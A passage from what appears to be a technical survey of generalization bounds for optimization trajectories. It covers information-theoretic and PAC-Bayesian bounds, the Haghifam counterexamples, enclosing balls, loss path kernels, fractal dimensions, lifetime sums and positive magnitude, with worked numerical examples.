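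A better prior follows the gradient of the expected risk, with the same noise. The KL divergence then depends only on the difference between the gradients of the empirical and expected risks, which shrinks as n grows. For continuous-time dynamics with the full gradient up to time τ, Dupuis and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

KL(ρ_S ‖ π) ≤ log(1/ζ) + L²βτ/n + 2β²τ²L⁴/n.

For β = 8 and τ = 50 (500 steps of 0.1), this is 9.4 instead of 100. For β = 500 it is about 25,000, worse than the 6,250 from the random walk. They also show that the Rademacher complexity of such a path grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, so the dependence term dominates the bound.

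In 2018, Mou and colleagues proved a bound for the final iterate alone in which the influence of early gradients decays exponentially, provided the loss is regularised. The path bound lacks this decay because it covers every iterate.

### Gradient descent without noise

Ordinary SGD adds no Gaussian noise. Given the sample, it can produce at most one path per batch order, and with continuous data a slightly different sample usually gives slightly different paths. A prior chosen without the sample then gives these paths zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite, as it is for the memoriser. Rounding on a computer makes the divergence finite but does not make it small. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on the dependence term is known for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

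A natural response is to add the noise only in the proof and to bound separately how much it changes the loss. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea for convex, L-Lipschitz losses and weights that stay in a ball of radius R. In this setting, stability arguments already show that gradient descent with about n² suitably small steps has an expected gap of order LR/√n in any dimension. The information bounds are LR√(2I/n), where I is the mutual information between the sample and the final weights, and LR√(8 CMI/n), where CMI is the conditional mutual information of Steinke and Zakynthinou. For some algorithms, both bounds are tight up to a constant.

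These bounds can fail completely for gradient descent. In the simpler of two constructions, there are 2n² coordinates, each example z is a unit vector along a randomly chosen coordinate, and the loss is −w·z. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes n² steps of size n^(−3/2). This puts a weight of 1/√n on each coordinate that occurs once in the training sample and leaves those that don't occur at 0. The loss is about −1/√n on a training example and almost always 0 on a new one, so the generalization gap is about 1/√n, or 0.0045 for 50,000 training examples.

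The non-zero weights identify the training examples. With probability about 0.37, all 2n examples in the double sample lie on different coordinates, in which case the weights reveal every sign. CMI is therefore at least about 0.37 n log 2, and the bound stays above 1.4 however large n becomes. The evaluated version of CMI, which uses only the losses, also fails, because a non-zero loss identifies a training example. With the best possible prior, the KL divergence for the final weights alone averages about 626,000 at this sample size, and the average for the full sequence of iterates is at least as large.

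In the other construction of Haghifam and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not fix the bound. Each example is a string of random bits, with more than 2^n coordinates for large n. On many coordinates every training example happens to have a 0, and gradient descent moves the weights on exactly those coordinates noticeably away from zero. The pattern of moved weights therefore reveals the sample. In so many dimensions, noise changes the loss by a constant amount unless its variance is of order 2^(−n), which is too small to hide the pattern. So the information term and the change in loss cannot both vanish, even if the noise is tuned with full knowledge of the data distribution. PAC-Bayesian bounds that use the same noise also fail, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

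These are worst cases, and they need far more dimensions than examples. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether the noise argument also fails for smooth or strongly convex losses. They also note that other information-theoretic bounds, with terms estimated from the data, have given non-vacuous values for SGLD on modern networks. Their result still rules out a general proof using the noise argument, even for convex problems that are easy to handle with stability arguments.

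### Counting only coarse information

The failure extends beyond gradient descent. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) constructs convex problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner memorises a large part of its training sample under some data distribution, which keeps CMI large.

What the weights reveal in these examples need not matter for the loss, and a bound can try to ignore it. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, multiply the weights by a random matrix that reduces them to a few dimensions, and then round the result. Mapping the rounded vector back to the original space gives a substitute model. For losses in [0, 1], the expected gap of the trained model is at most

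E √( 2 CMI_c / n ) + ε,

where CMI_c is the information that the compressed vector reveals for a given double sample and projection. The distortion ε is an upper bound on how far the trained model's expected gap exceeds the substitute's.

The trade-off resembles the choice of radius for a cover. In the 2024 counterexamples, the dimension grows at least as fast as n⁴ log n. Projecting to a much smaller space removes most of the information but barely changes the gap, and the bound falls as 1/√n. For some non-convex problems with a linear structure, Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain the slower rate n^(−1/4). They also report that an earlier bound based on lossy compression tends to zero on the counterexample for gradient descent. Wang and Mao, they report, handled the same counterexample using a form of stability.

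The method helps only if the distortion is easier to bound than the gap itself. Haghifam and colleagues had already pointed out the extreme case, in which the substitute ignores the data. Such a substitute reveals nothing, but the distortion is then the original gap, so the argument is circular. Sefidgaran and colleagues use a random projection, which lets them bound the distortion by standard concentration inequalities without accounting for the dependence between the weights and the sample. Their theorem concerns the expected gap of a single output. For a training path, the compression would have to preserve the largest gap among all the iterates.

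## Enclosing the path in a set fixed before the data

One attempt to save the classical theorem applied it to the union of the paths over all likely samples. That union is hard to describe, but a proof can replace it with any larger set whose complexity is easy to bound, such as a ball. Suppose that H is a set of models fixed before the data, and that the training path lies inside H with probability at least 1 − ζ₁. Then with probability at least 1 − ζ − ζ₁,

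G_S(W_S) ≤ 2 Rad_S(H) + 3B √( log(1/ζ) / (2n) ).

This bound needs no stability parameter or information term. But it depends on every model in H, including those that training never returns, so Nagarajan and Kolter's lower bound rules out the method for the problems they constructed.

### How to check such a proof

H may depend on the data distribution, the algorithm, the starting weights and the batch order, but not on the training sample S. In other words, someone with full knowledge of the distribution could have written H down before S was drawn. We don't have to be able to compute H, as long as we can bound its complexity.

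Proofs often come close to failing this test because they use a number measured after training. Suppose we train a linear model, find that its weights have moved a distance of 5 from the start, and apply the theorem to the ball of radius 5. The radius then depends on the sample S, which causes the same problem as choosing λ in the PAC-Bayesian bound after seeing the sample.

The solution is again a grid chosen before training, with the failure probability split among the radii. One can then use the smallest radius on the grid that contains the path. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, a ball of radius r has complexity at most r/√n. With B = 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a measured radius of 5 gives:

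| Radii | Radius used | Complexity term | Confidence term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fixed in advance | 5 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| 20 radii, each double the last, from 1 | 8 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.095 |
| 140 radii, each 10% above the last, from 1 | at most 5.5 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.076 |

Both grids reach a radius of about half a million. With the doubling grid, most of the increase in the bound comes from rounding the radius up from 5 to 8, and the union bound adds only 0.007. The grid can also be infinite. If the j-th radius gets a failure probability of ζ/(j(j+1)), these probabilities sum to ζ, and the term added by the union bound grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the radius.

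Omitting the grid is a small, repairable mistake when the set depends on the sample S only through one number. It is much more serious when S determines the set's shape or position. For example, the model that memorises coin flips always lies in a ball of radius 0 around itself, but no small grid of centres could contain that model for every sample.

### A ball around the starting weights

The simplest centre is the starting point w_0, which is usually random but drawn before the data. Analyses of very wide networks use this ball. When a network is wide enough, its weights barely move during training, and its output is almost linear in them:

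f(w, x) ≈ f(w_0, x) + φ(x) · (w − w_0),

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w_0. The inner products φ(x) · φ(x′) form the neural tangent kernel. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel.

Each model in a ball of radius r around a fixed centre u has weights w = u + v, where v has length at most r, so its prediction is u · φ(x) + v · φ(x). The first term is the same for every model in the ball, so a standard lemma bounds the complexity of an L-Lipschitz loss by L times the complexity of the second term. The largest signed average of v · φ(x_i) over all such v is (r/n) ‖Σ_i ε_i φ(x_i)‖, and its mean is at most r/√n if every φ(x_i) has length at most 1. The ball therefore has complexity at most Lr/√n, regardless of the number of weights.

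To find the radius, let M be the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs and y the vector of labels, and suppose the network's initial output is 0. The shortest weight change that fits the labels exactly has squared length

yᵀ M⁻¹ y = Σ_k (q_k · y)² / λ_k,

where λ_k and q_k are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of M. With a small enough step size, gradient descent on the squared loss moves steadily towards this solution in each direction, so the whole path stays in the ball.

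In 2019, Arora and others proved a bound of this kind for two-layer networks. *Do Kernel and Neural Embeddings Help in Training and Generalization?* (2019) summarises their bound as dominated by the same expression, with M computed for an infinitely wide network. The eigenvalues also control the speed of training, because each step multiplies the error along q_k by 1 − ηλ_k. Labels that align with the directions q_k with large eigenvalues are therefore quick to learn and need only a small ball.

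To check the method on random labels, let each label be independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value of yᵀM⁻¹y is then the sum of the 1/λ_k, which is at least n because the eigenvalues average at most 1. The radius is therefore typically √n or more, which makes the complexity bound at least about L, so the method correctly gives no guarantee. The radius needs a grid because it depends on the labels, but the centre does not.

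The limitation is the linear approximation. Where it does not hold, a network's weights can move far from w_0, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments the distance grew with the sample size.

Rácz, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization dependent generalization bound for ReLU networks based on sensitivity*, start from the same approximation and bound the weight change through tangent sensitivity, which measures how much the gradient φ(x) changes when the input changes. Their theorem holds the training data constant, uses them to define the set of reachable networks, and then compares the expected risk with the average loss on a separate random sample. It therefore applies to test data and does not bound the generalisation gap on the training sample. Such a bound would also have to account for how the set changes with the training data.

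### A ball around the path for the true distribution

A better centre can make the ball much smaller. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) studies gradient descent on the full sample, starting from 0, without regularisation or projection. The loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in a linear prediction w · φ(x), with φ(x) of length at most 1. This setting covers logistic regression and support vector machines. The centres are the iterates u_0, u_1, … of gradient descent on the expected risk R. Nobody can compute these points, but they depend only on the distribution, so they are fixed before the sample is drawn.

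It remains to show that the real iterates w_t stay close to u_t. Let d_t be the distance between them, and let g_t be the length of ∇R_S(u_t) − ∇R(u_t), the error in the sample gradient at the centre. Expanding the square after one step gives

d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² − 2η [∇R_S(w_t) − ∇R(u_t)] · (w_t − u_t) + 4η²L².

Add and subtract ∇R_S(u_t) inside the bracket. Convexity makes [∇R_S(w_t) − ∇R_S(u_t)] · (w_t − u_t) non-negative, so we can drop that part. What remains is

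d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² + 2η g_t d_t + 4η²L².

The gradient error is now measured at u_t, which is fixed in advance. It is the length of an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, so its expected value is at most L/√n. This argument would fail at w_t, because w_t depends on the same examples as the gradient. Amir and colleagues point out that the two gradients can differ greatly at w_t after only two steps.

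Summing over T steps and writing ρ for the largest distance gives ρ² ≤ 2ηρ Σ_t g_t + 4η²L²T. Hence ρ ≤ 2η Σ_t g_t + 2ηL√T, and

E ρ ≤ 2ηLT/√n + 2ηL√T.

Amir and colleagues prove a bound of this order with slightly larger constants, and a high-probability version with an extra logarithmic factor. They also show that no other fixed sequence of centres can improve the bound in general by more than that factor.

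With T = n steps of size η = 1/(L√n), the expected distance is at most 4, whatever the sample size or dimension. But the weights can move as far as ηLT = √n from the origin, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples. A ball of that radius around the origin would give a vacuous bound.

The same argument covers the whole path with high probability. Suppose L = 1 and the predictions are clipped so that losses lie between 0 and 1. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the average of the g_t raises the radius from 4 to 9.4. With probability at least 0.975, the path then lies in a union of 50,000 balls of this radius, one around each u_t. Each ball has an expected worst-case gap of at most 2 × 9.4/√n = 0.084, and splitting the remaining 0.025 failure probability among the balls adds 0.012. With 95% confidence, no iterate has a gap above 0.096. The radius depends on η, L, T and n rather than on the trained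 model, so this calculation needs no grid.

Amir and colleagues use the ball to bound the risk of the average iterate relative to the best weight vector of length at most b. Two errors contribute. The gap is of order L/√n up to logarithms, and the optimisation error, which is how far the empirical risk remains above its minimum over those vectors, is at most

ηL² + b²/(ηT) = L(1 + b²)/√n.

So an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε² steps, which is optimal up to logarithms for fixed b and L.

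A ball around the origin cannot achieve this rate. Its radius may have to be as large as ηLT, so the gap term is of order ηL²T/√n, while the optimisation error is at least of order 1/(ηT) on some problems. Choosing ηT to balance the two makes both of order L/n^(1/4), or 0.067L instead of 0.0045L at 50,000 examples. Amir and colleagues use a one-dimensional example, in which every data point has the same loss Lw, to prove that the argument cannot give a better rate. All samples then produce the same path, so the gap is 0 and a ball around u_t could have radius 0. A ball around the origin must still grow with T, because the path moves steadily away from the origin.

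A stability argument gives no better bound with these step sizes. When the loss is not smooth, replacing one example can move the result of training by a constant distance, so the stability parameter is of order L and the resulting bound is useless. Enclosing the path in a ball works even when the path moves a constant distance from the fixed centre, because the Rademacher complexity of the ball includes the factor 1/√n.

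The distance estimate holds for every convex Lipschitz loss, but the complexity estimate requires linear predictions. For general convex losses, the complexity of a high-dimensional ball has no such bound, and gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. For deep networks, the distance estimate also fails because the term we dropped using convexity can push the two paths apart.

### The loss path kernel

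For a nonlinear model, one can describe the loss function that training produces instead of the position of the weights. Take gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to 0:

dw/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i ∇ℓ(w(t), z_i).

By the chain rule, the loss on any example z, seen or unseen, changes at the rate

dℓ(w(t), z)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i ∇ℓ(w(t), z) · ∇ℓ(w(t), z_i).

Define the loss path kernel as the integral of these inner products along the path:

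K_T(z, z′; S) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w(t), z) · ∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt.

Integrating from 0 to T then gives

**ℓ(w(T), z) = ℓ(w_0, z) − (1/n) Σ_i K_T(z, z_i; S).**

Training lowers the loss on z to the extent that the loss gradients at z have pointed the same way as those at the training examples. Chen, Huang and others introduced the identity in 2023, and it is exact for any differentiable model. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives similar formulas for the expected output under stochastic training. Momentum gives past gradients exponentially decaying weights, and adaptive optimisers rescale the gradients in the kernel.

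Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use the identity to define a class of loss functions. Each member is the final loss function of a run on some other sample S′:

ℓ(w_0, z) − (1/n) Σ_i K_T(z, z_i′; S′).

S′ ranges over a set 𝕊 of samples for which no kernel value exceeds a constant Δ and (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} K_T(z_i′, z_j′; S′) is at most r², so r acts as a radius. For the actual run, this average is the integral of ‖∇R_S(w(t))‖², which equals the drop in training loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, r therefore never needs to exceed 1.

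For an L-Lipschitz, smooth loss, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

R(w(T)) − R_S(w(T)) ≤ Γ + e_n + 3 √( log(4n/ζ) / (2n) ),

Γ = (2/n) √( R_S(w_0) − R_S(w(T)) ) · √( Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w(t), z_i)‖² dt ).

Γ depends only on the training data. It is small when the individual gradients shrink quickly, and it never exceeds 2L√(T/n). For squared loss with a fixed kernel, labels ±1, a zero start and no input whose kernel value with itself exceeds 1, Γ is at most √(yᵀM⁻¹y/n), which agrees with the bound for the ball around the starting weights. The remainder e_n is of order √T/n^(3/4) for strongly convex losses, up to logarithms. For convex losses, its order is the smaller of T/n^(3/4) and √(T/n). For non-convex losses, it is the smaller of e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) and √(T/n).

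Chen and colleagues also compute Γ for a target that depends on a single direction in d dimensions, using a known analysis of a two-layer network. Γ tends to 0 once n is well above d^(s/2+2), where s is the degree of the first non-zero term in an expansion of the target. A fixed kernel needs about d^p examples for a polynomial of degree p, which can be many more.

### How the kernel class depends on the sample

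The class depends on the actual run in two places. One is the radius r, which is measured after training. The proof handles this correctly by taking a union bound over the n radii 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, which puts a factor of n inside the logarithm. At 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.037. A grid of 17 radii, each double the last, would reduce this term to 0.025 but could double Γ, so the finer grid is better unless Γ is below about 0.01.

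The set 𝕊 does not pass the test. In the proof of the June 2025 preprint, it contains samples S′ whose kernels satisfy

Σ_i K_T(z_i, z_i; S′) ≤ Σ_i K_T(z_i, z_i; S) + a small correction.

The z_i are the training examples, so S determines 𝕊 and the class changes with S. A lemma shows that the inequality holds with high probability for two independent samples, but that does not make the class fixed, and the proof takes no union over the possible sets 𝕊.

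A second problem is in the estimate of the class's Rademacher complexity, which has to control the largest value of Σ_{i≠j} ε_i ε_j K_T(z_i, z_j; S′) over all kernels in the class. The proof bounds this sum for one kernel at a time, with no union bound over kernels, and a term of order n later reappears as √n. Bounding one kernel at a time cannot work for an arbitrary family. Suppose the family contains, for every sign pattern s, a kernel with values Δ s_i s_j. Each kernel has a diagonal sum of nΔ, but the kernel with s = ε makes the double sum about n²Δ.

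The 2023 bound included a term for how much the kernels differ between samples, and Chen and colleagues removed it because it can be of order n². Stability reduces this term. For convex losses, their lemma puts a typical kernel value within order T²/√n of its mean. If every kernel in the class were that close on every pair, the term would add about T/n^(1/4) to the bound, compared with the T/n^(3/4) they state. At 50,000 examples, 1/n^(1/4) is about 0.067 and 1/n^(3/4) is about 0.0003. Until someone repairs these steps, Γ may predict the gap, but the theorem does not guarantee that Γ bounds it.

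Chen and colleagues tested Γ in that role by training a two-layer network with 400 hidden units on 4,000 images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They ran 8,000 steps of size 0.01, so T = 80. Γ rose at first and then levelled off, as the measured gap did, and Γ increased when they replaced more of the labels with random ones. An older bound based on the norms of the weights came to 12,557 for the same network. They report similar agreement for the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained on all of CIFAR-10 for 50 passes with batches of 128.

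The plots show only the theorem's Γ term. At 4,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.12. The remainder is also significant. For non-convex losses, it is of lower order than Γ's worst case only if T is at most about log √n, which is 4.1 here. At T = 80, the theorem gives a remainder of order √(T/n), the same order as Γ's worst case.

Chen and colleagues suggest watching Γ to decide when to stop training. That would require a bound that holds at all times at once, but the theorem fixes T in advance. A valid bound at each fixed time would be easy to extend to all times. The loss changes at a rate of at most L², so a grid of times spaced 1/(L²n) apart would cover the path to within about 2/n and add only a logarithmic term to the bound.

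### The functions explored by the path

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, build a set directly from the path, so it is not fixed in advance. They try to account for its dependence on the data with multiplying factors.

They begin by splitting the final gap into the changes made by each update. The starting weights are independent of S, so their expected gap is 0. For small steps, the update from w_t to w_{t+1} changes the gap by about

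(w_{t+1} − w_t) · [∇R(w_t) − ∇R_S(w_t)].

They then form the set of all functions Σ_t v_t · ∇ℓ(w_t, z) in which each vector v_t is no longer than the full-gradient step η‖∇R_S(w_t)‖. Its Rademacher complexity is easy to bound because each v_t can be chosen separately. Let s_t² be the average squared length of the example gradients at w_t. A signed average of these gradients has expected length at most s_t/√n, so twice the complexity is at most

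C = (2/√n) Σ_t η ‖∇R_S(w_t)‖ s_t.

To first order, η‖∇R_S(w_t)‖² is the expected drop in training loss at step t. C is therefore the sum of these drops, each multiplied by the ratio s_t/‖∇R_S(w_t)‖. This ratio is large when the gradients of individual examples point in different directions.

The main assumption is that ‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ γ‖∇R_S(w)‖ at every point of the path. Under it, Fu and colleagues prove that the expected gap of the final model is at most γ′ V C, plus a term that vanishes with the step size. The factor γ′ is γ times a correction for subsets of the sample whose gradients are unusually large. V is the largest value along the path of

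‖∇R_S(w)‖ / E_ε ‖(1/n) Σ_i ε_i ∇ℓ(w, z_i)‖.

The term γ′VC is at least 2γ′ times the total drop in training loss, for any number of examples n. The denominator of V is the length of a randomly signed average, which is at most s_t/√n, so V is at least √n ‖∇R_S(w_t)‖/s_t at every step. This cancels both the 1/√n in C and the ratio of gradient lengths. Fu and colleagues treat V as constant in n, which would make the bound shrink as 1/√n.

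The theorem holds for the same reason. By the assumption, an update of expected length η‖∇R_S(w_t)‖ can raise the expected gap by at most 1 + γ times the drop in loss at that step. Summing over the steps bounds the expected gap by (1 + γ) times the total drop in loss, without Rademacher complexity or a fixed set. When γ ≥ 1, the published bound is at least this large.

In a toy regression with 100 training examples, the measured gap was 1.49. A version of the bound gave 3.62, while two stability bounds gave 4.04 and 4,417. For VGG13, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues plotted C without γ′ and V. This quantity followed the gap after early training and rose with label noise. The ratio of gradient lengths that defines γ stayed near 1 early on but grew once the training loss became small, so the assumption is least reliable for models that fit their training data almost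 exactly.

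## Measuring the size of a path

Stability and information terms account for the dependence between the path and the sample. The remaining term is the Rademacher complexity of the path, measured on the training sample in the information bounds and on J fresh examples in the block lemma of Tuci and colleagues. Like Massart's lemma, the inequalities below hold for a set chosen after seeing the sample, so we can look at the path before deciding which inequality to use.

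### The plain count

For T iterates, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by B√(2 log T/n). With B = 1 and n = 50,000, this is 0.0158 for 500 iterates and 0.0248 for 5 million. The gap bound contains twice the complexity, so a finer measure can lower an information bound by at most 0.032 for 500 iterates. The reduction can be larger in the block lemma, where J replaces n and the count made up 0.100 of the 0.150 in the earlier example.

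The count ignores distance, and 500 iterates that nearly coincide should cost less than 500 that lie far apart. The easiest correction is to pick a reference iterate v and subtract its loss on each example from the losses of all the others. The signed average of v's losses has mean zero, so this leaves the complexity unchanged. Massart's lemma then gives

Rad_S(W) ≤ D √( 2 log T / n ),

where D is the largest root-mean-square difference, over the training examples, between the losses of an iterate and those of v. This centred count never exceeds the plain one, because D is at most B. For a late stretch of training with D = 0.1, it costs 0.0016 instead of 0.0158.

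### Fractal dimensions

For a continuous-time path, we need a cover instead of a count. The box-counting dimension describes how the covering number N_δ grows as the radius δ shrinks:

dim W = lim sup_{δ→0} log N_δ / log(1/δ).

A smooth curve of length ℓ needs about ℓ/(2δ) balls, so its dimension is 1. A filled square has dimension 2.

Training can also produce sets of fractional dimension. Let each example z be 0 or 1, let the loss be (w − z)², and run SGD on one example at a time from w = 0 with step size 1/3. The update is w → w/3 + 2z/3, which moves the weight into the lower third of the unit interval if z = 0 and into the upper third if z = 1. After m steps, the weight lies in one of 2^m intervals of length 3^(−m). Over an endless run, the iterates fill out the Cantor set, whose dimension is log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63. Covering the set with 64 intervals bounds the set's Rademacher complexity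 by 0.0143 at 50,000 examples, however long the run lasts.

Şimşekli and others brought this idea to generalisation bounds in 2020. They modelled SGD as a continuous-time process with heavy-tailed noise, which makes occasional large jumps. As Sachs and colleagues summarise this line of work, the resulting bounds have the form

√( (dim W_S + I_∞ + log(1/ζ)) / n )

up to constants and smaller factors. Heavier tails give a smaller dimension, since a path that moves in jumps leaves much of the space between them empty. In two or more dimensions, a Brownian path has dimension 2, while a stable process with tail index 1.5 has dimension 1.5. In 2022, Tan, Zhang and Liu modelled the gradient noise as fractional Brownian motion instead. Its increments are correlated over time, and a parameter H between 0 and 1 sets how smooth it is. In a space of many dimensions such a path has dimension 1/H, so smoother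 paths give smaller bounds.

*Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* changed the distance. It measures how far apart two models are by the average absolute difference between their losses on the training examples,

ρ_S(w, v) = (1/n) Σ_i |ℓ(w, z_i) − ℓ(v, z_i)|.

ρ_S is a pseudometric, so different weight vectors can be at distance 0. Moving a distance δ in ρ_S changes a signed average of the losses by at most δ, so covers in this distance need no Lipschitz constant. But the 0–1 loss allows at most 2^n patterns of losses on the sample, so N_δ stops growing as δ shrinks, and every set has dimension 0.

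Dimension also does not depend on scale. A curve of length 10 and a curve of length 10,000 both have dimension 1, although the second takes about a thousand times as many balls to cover. Published bounds handle this by requiring δ to be small enough that log N_δ ≤ 2 dim W · log(1/δ). For a smooth curve of length ℓ, that means δ below about 2/ℓ. The bounds therefore still depend on length, through a threshold on δ that the theorems do not specify.

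An actual training run produces a finite set of iterates, and any finite set has dimension 0, because N_δ never exceeds the number of points while log(1/δ) grows without limit. The inequality above would then imply that a single ball of any small radius covers the whole path, which is false for two distinct iterates. The dimension theorems therefore apply to idealised infinite paths, not to the iterates that a computer produces.

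### A dimension for finite sets

Sachs and colleagues use a definition by Alonso that gives finite sets a non-zero dimension. For a finite set C, let Δ be the largest distance between two points, and let ∇ be the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour. Cover C with subsets of at least two points each, none with a diameter above ∇, and let M be the smallest number of subsets that suffices. If ∇ < Δ, the finite Minkowski dimension is

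log M / log(Δ/∇).

For 500 iterates evenly spaced along a line, the subsets are neighbouring pairs, so M = 250. The ratio Δ/∇ is 499, and the dimension is ln 250 / ln 499 = 5.52/6.21 = 0.89.

Sachs and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by L∇ + B√(dim · log(Δ/∇)/n) and apply this bound to the set of all outputs from exchanged samples. The product dim · log(Δ/∇) equals log M, so the dimension cancels and the bound reduces to the covering lemma at the single radius ∇. For the evenly spaced iterates, halving the number of balls reduces the square-root term only slightly, and the added L∇ can easily exceed that reduction. One isolated iterate is enough to make both ∇ and the bound large.

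### Lifetime sums

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, drop the dimension and use a quantity from which researchers had been estimating it. Join the iterates by the tree of smallest total length, called the minimum spanning tree. The lifetime sum is

E_α = Σ |e|^α,

where e runs over the edges of the tree and |e| is the length of an edge.

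If an optimiser visits positions 0, 4 and 1 on a line, in that order, it travels 4 + 3 = 7. The minimum spanning tree joins 0 to 1 and 1 to 4, so E_1 = 1 + 3 = 4. For the same tree, E_{1/2} = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73 and E_0 = 2, the number of edges. The tree does not depend on the order of the iterates, so an optimiser that keeps returning to the same places adds little to E_1.

The name comes from topological data analysis. If we connect all points within distance t of each other and increase t from 0, the three separate points become two clusters at t = 1 and one cluster at t = 3. These values of t are the lifetimes of the clusters, and they always equal the edge lengths of the tree.

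Lifetime sums determine the box-counting dimension of an infinite set. For example, points that divide the unit interval into N equal gaps give E_α = N · N^(−α) = N^(1−α), which stays bounded as N grows only if α is at least 1, the dimension of the interval. In general, the dimension is the value of α above which E_α stays bounded over all finite subsets. Birdal and others used this in 2021 to estimate a dimension from the iterates of a training run. Andreeva and colleagues bound the generalization gap by E_α itself, which is meaningful for a finite path.

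The proof uses the tree to bound the size of a cover. We choose as many iterates as possible with all pairwise distances above δ, and call their number P. Balls of radius δ around them cover the path, since otherwise we could add another iterate. A walk around the tree that crosses every edge twice and returns to the start has length 2E_1. It visits all P iterates and travels more than δ between each one and the next, so if P is at least 2, it is at most 2E_1/δ. The same argument works for α < 1, because distances raised to the power α still satisfy the triangle inequality.

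Setting δ = B/(L√n) in the covering lemma gives the bound of Andreeva and colleagues for every α from 0 to 1:

Rad_S(W) ≤ B/√n + B √( 2 log(1 + K E_α) / n ), with K = 2(2L√n/B)^α.

(The walk gives a slightly better K, without the inner factor of 2.) The theorem on the worst-case gap doubles this expression and adds the total mutual information term. For α = 0, the logarithm is log(2T − 1), close to the plain count. Since the inequality holds for every path and sample, we can choose α after training.

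For α = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 500, K is 894 L/B. The logarithm in the theorem is smaller than log T only if 894 E_1 L/B is below 499, which means the total tree length E_1 is below about 0.56 B/L. The lifetime bound also contains the term B/√n, and with that term included, the whole bound improves on the plain count only for trees shorter than 0.026 B/L. On such a path, the loss on any example differs between two iterates by at most 2.6% of its maximum.

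Tuci and colleagues combine the same inequality with the block lemma. They keep √n inside K, although the complexity there involves only J examples and √J is enough. With β_n = 1/n and J = n^(2/3) ≈ 1,357, replacing √n with √J raises the two thresholds to 3.4 B/L and 0.16 B/L. Their version requires Euclidean distances between weights, because ρ_S measures losses on the training sample and does not guarantee anything about losses on the fresh examples.

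### Positive magnitude

Magnitude, introduced by Leinster, is an effective number of points. At scale s, give every point b of a finite set a weight β(b) so that, for every point a,

Σ_b exp(−s · distance(a, b)) β(b) = 1.

The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For finite sets with the Euclidean distance, these equations always have exactly one solution.

For two points at distance d, both weights are equal by symmetry, and the equation is β(1 + e^(−sd)) = 1. The magnitude is therefore

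2 / (1 + e^(−sd)).

Take two points a distance d apart and multiply distances by a scale factor s. The magnitude of the pair is close to 1 when sd is small and close to 2 when sd is large, so the points count as one or as two depending on the scale. At sd = 1 the magnitude is 1.46.

For points on a line, the same calculation gives a magnitude of 1 plus tanh(s · gap/2) for each gap between neighbours. The three iterates at 0, 1 and 4 have magnitude 1 + tanh(0.5) + tanh(1.5) = 2.37 at s = 1. The magnitude is 1.20 at s = 0.1 and almost exactly 3 at s = 10.

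A point's weight can be negative when many other points are close to it. Suppose one iterate has ten neighbours at distance 1 in ten perpendicular directions. At s = 1, each neighbour has weight 0.345 and the central iterate has weight −0.267, so the magnitude is 3.18. The positive magnitude, PMag, is the sum of only the positive weights, which is 3.45 here. Andreeva and colleagues introduced it because the proof of their bound requires nonnegative weights.

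Write PMag(sL) for the positive magnitude at scale sL. For every s > 0,

**Rad_S(W) ≤ log PMag(sL) / s + sB²/(2n).**

To prove this, let X_w be the signed average of the losses of w. For any iterate a, dropping the negative weights from the defining equation gives

1 ≤ Σ_b exp(−sL · distance(a, b)) β₊(b),

where β₊(b) is β(b) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is L-Lipschitz, so X_a − X_b is at most L times the distance between a and b. Each exponential is therefore at most exp(sX_b − sX_a). Multiplying through by exp(sX_a) gives

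exp(sX_a) ≤ Σ_b β₊(b) exp(sX_b).

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so the inequality also holds for the iterate with the largest signed average. Now average over the signs. As in the proof of Massart's lemma, each exp(sX_b) has expectation at most exp(s²B²/(2n)). By Jensen's inequality, exp(s · Rad_S(W)) is at most the expectation of the left-hand side at that iterate, so

exp(s · Rad_S(W)) ≤ PMag(sL) · exp(s²B²/(2n)).

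Taking logarithms and dividing by s completes the proof.

Massart's proof is the same calculation with a weight of 1 on every model. If no weight is negative, none can exceed 1, so the positive magnitude is at most T and the bound is at least as good as the one from the plain count. The best s for the plain count is √(2n log T)/B, or 788/B in the running example. At that scale, iterates closer than about 0.001 B/L begin to merge.

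Andreeva and colleagues suggest s = √n, which gives a rate of 1/√n, and also use s = 0.01 in experiments. As s tends to 0, the bound for iterates on a line of length ℓ tends to Lℓ/2. This bound is trivial because no loss can differ from its value at the midpoint by more than Lℓ/2. With a very small s, the bound therefore depends on how far the path extends rather than how many distinct models it contains. We can choose s after training, as with α, because the inequality holds for all s at once.

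### The measures on one path

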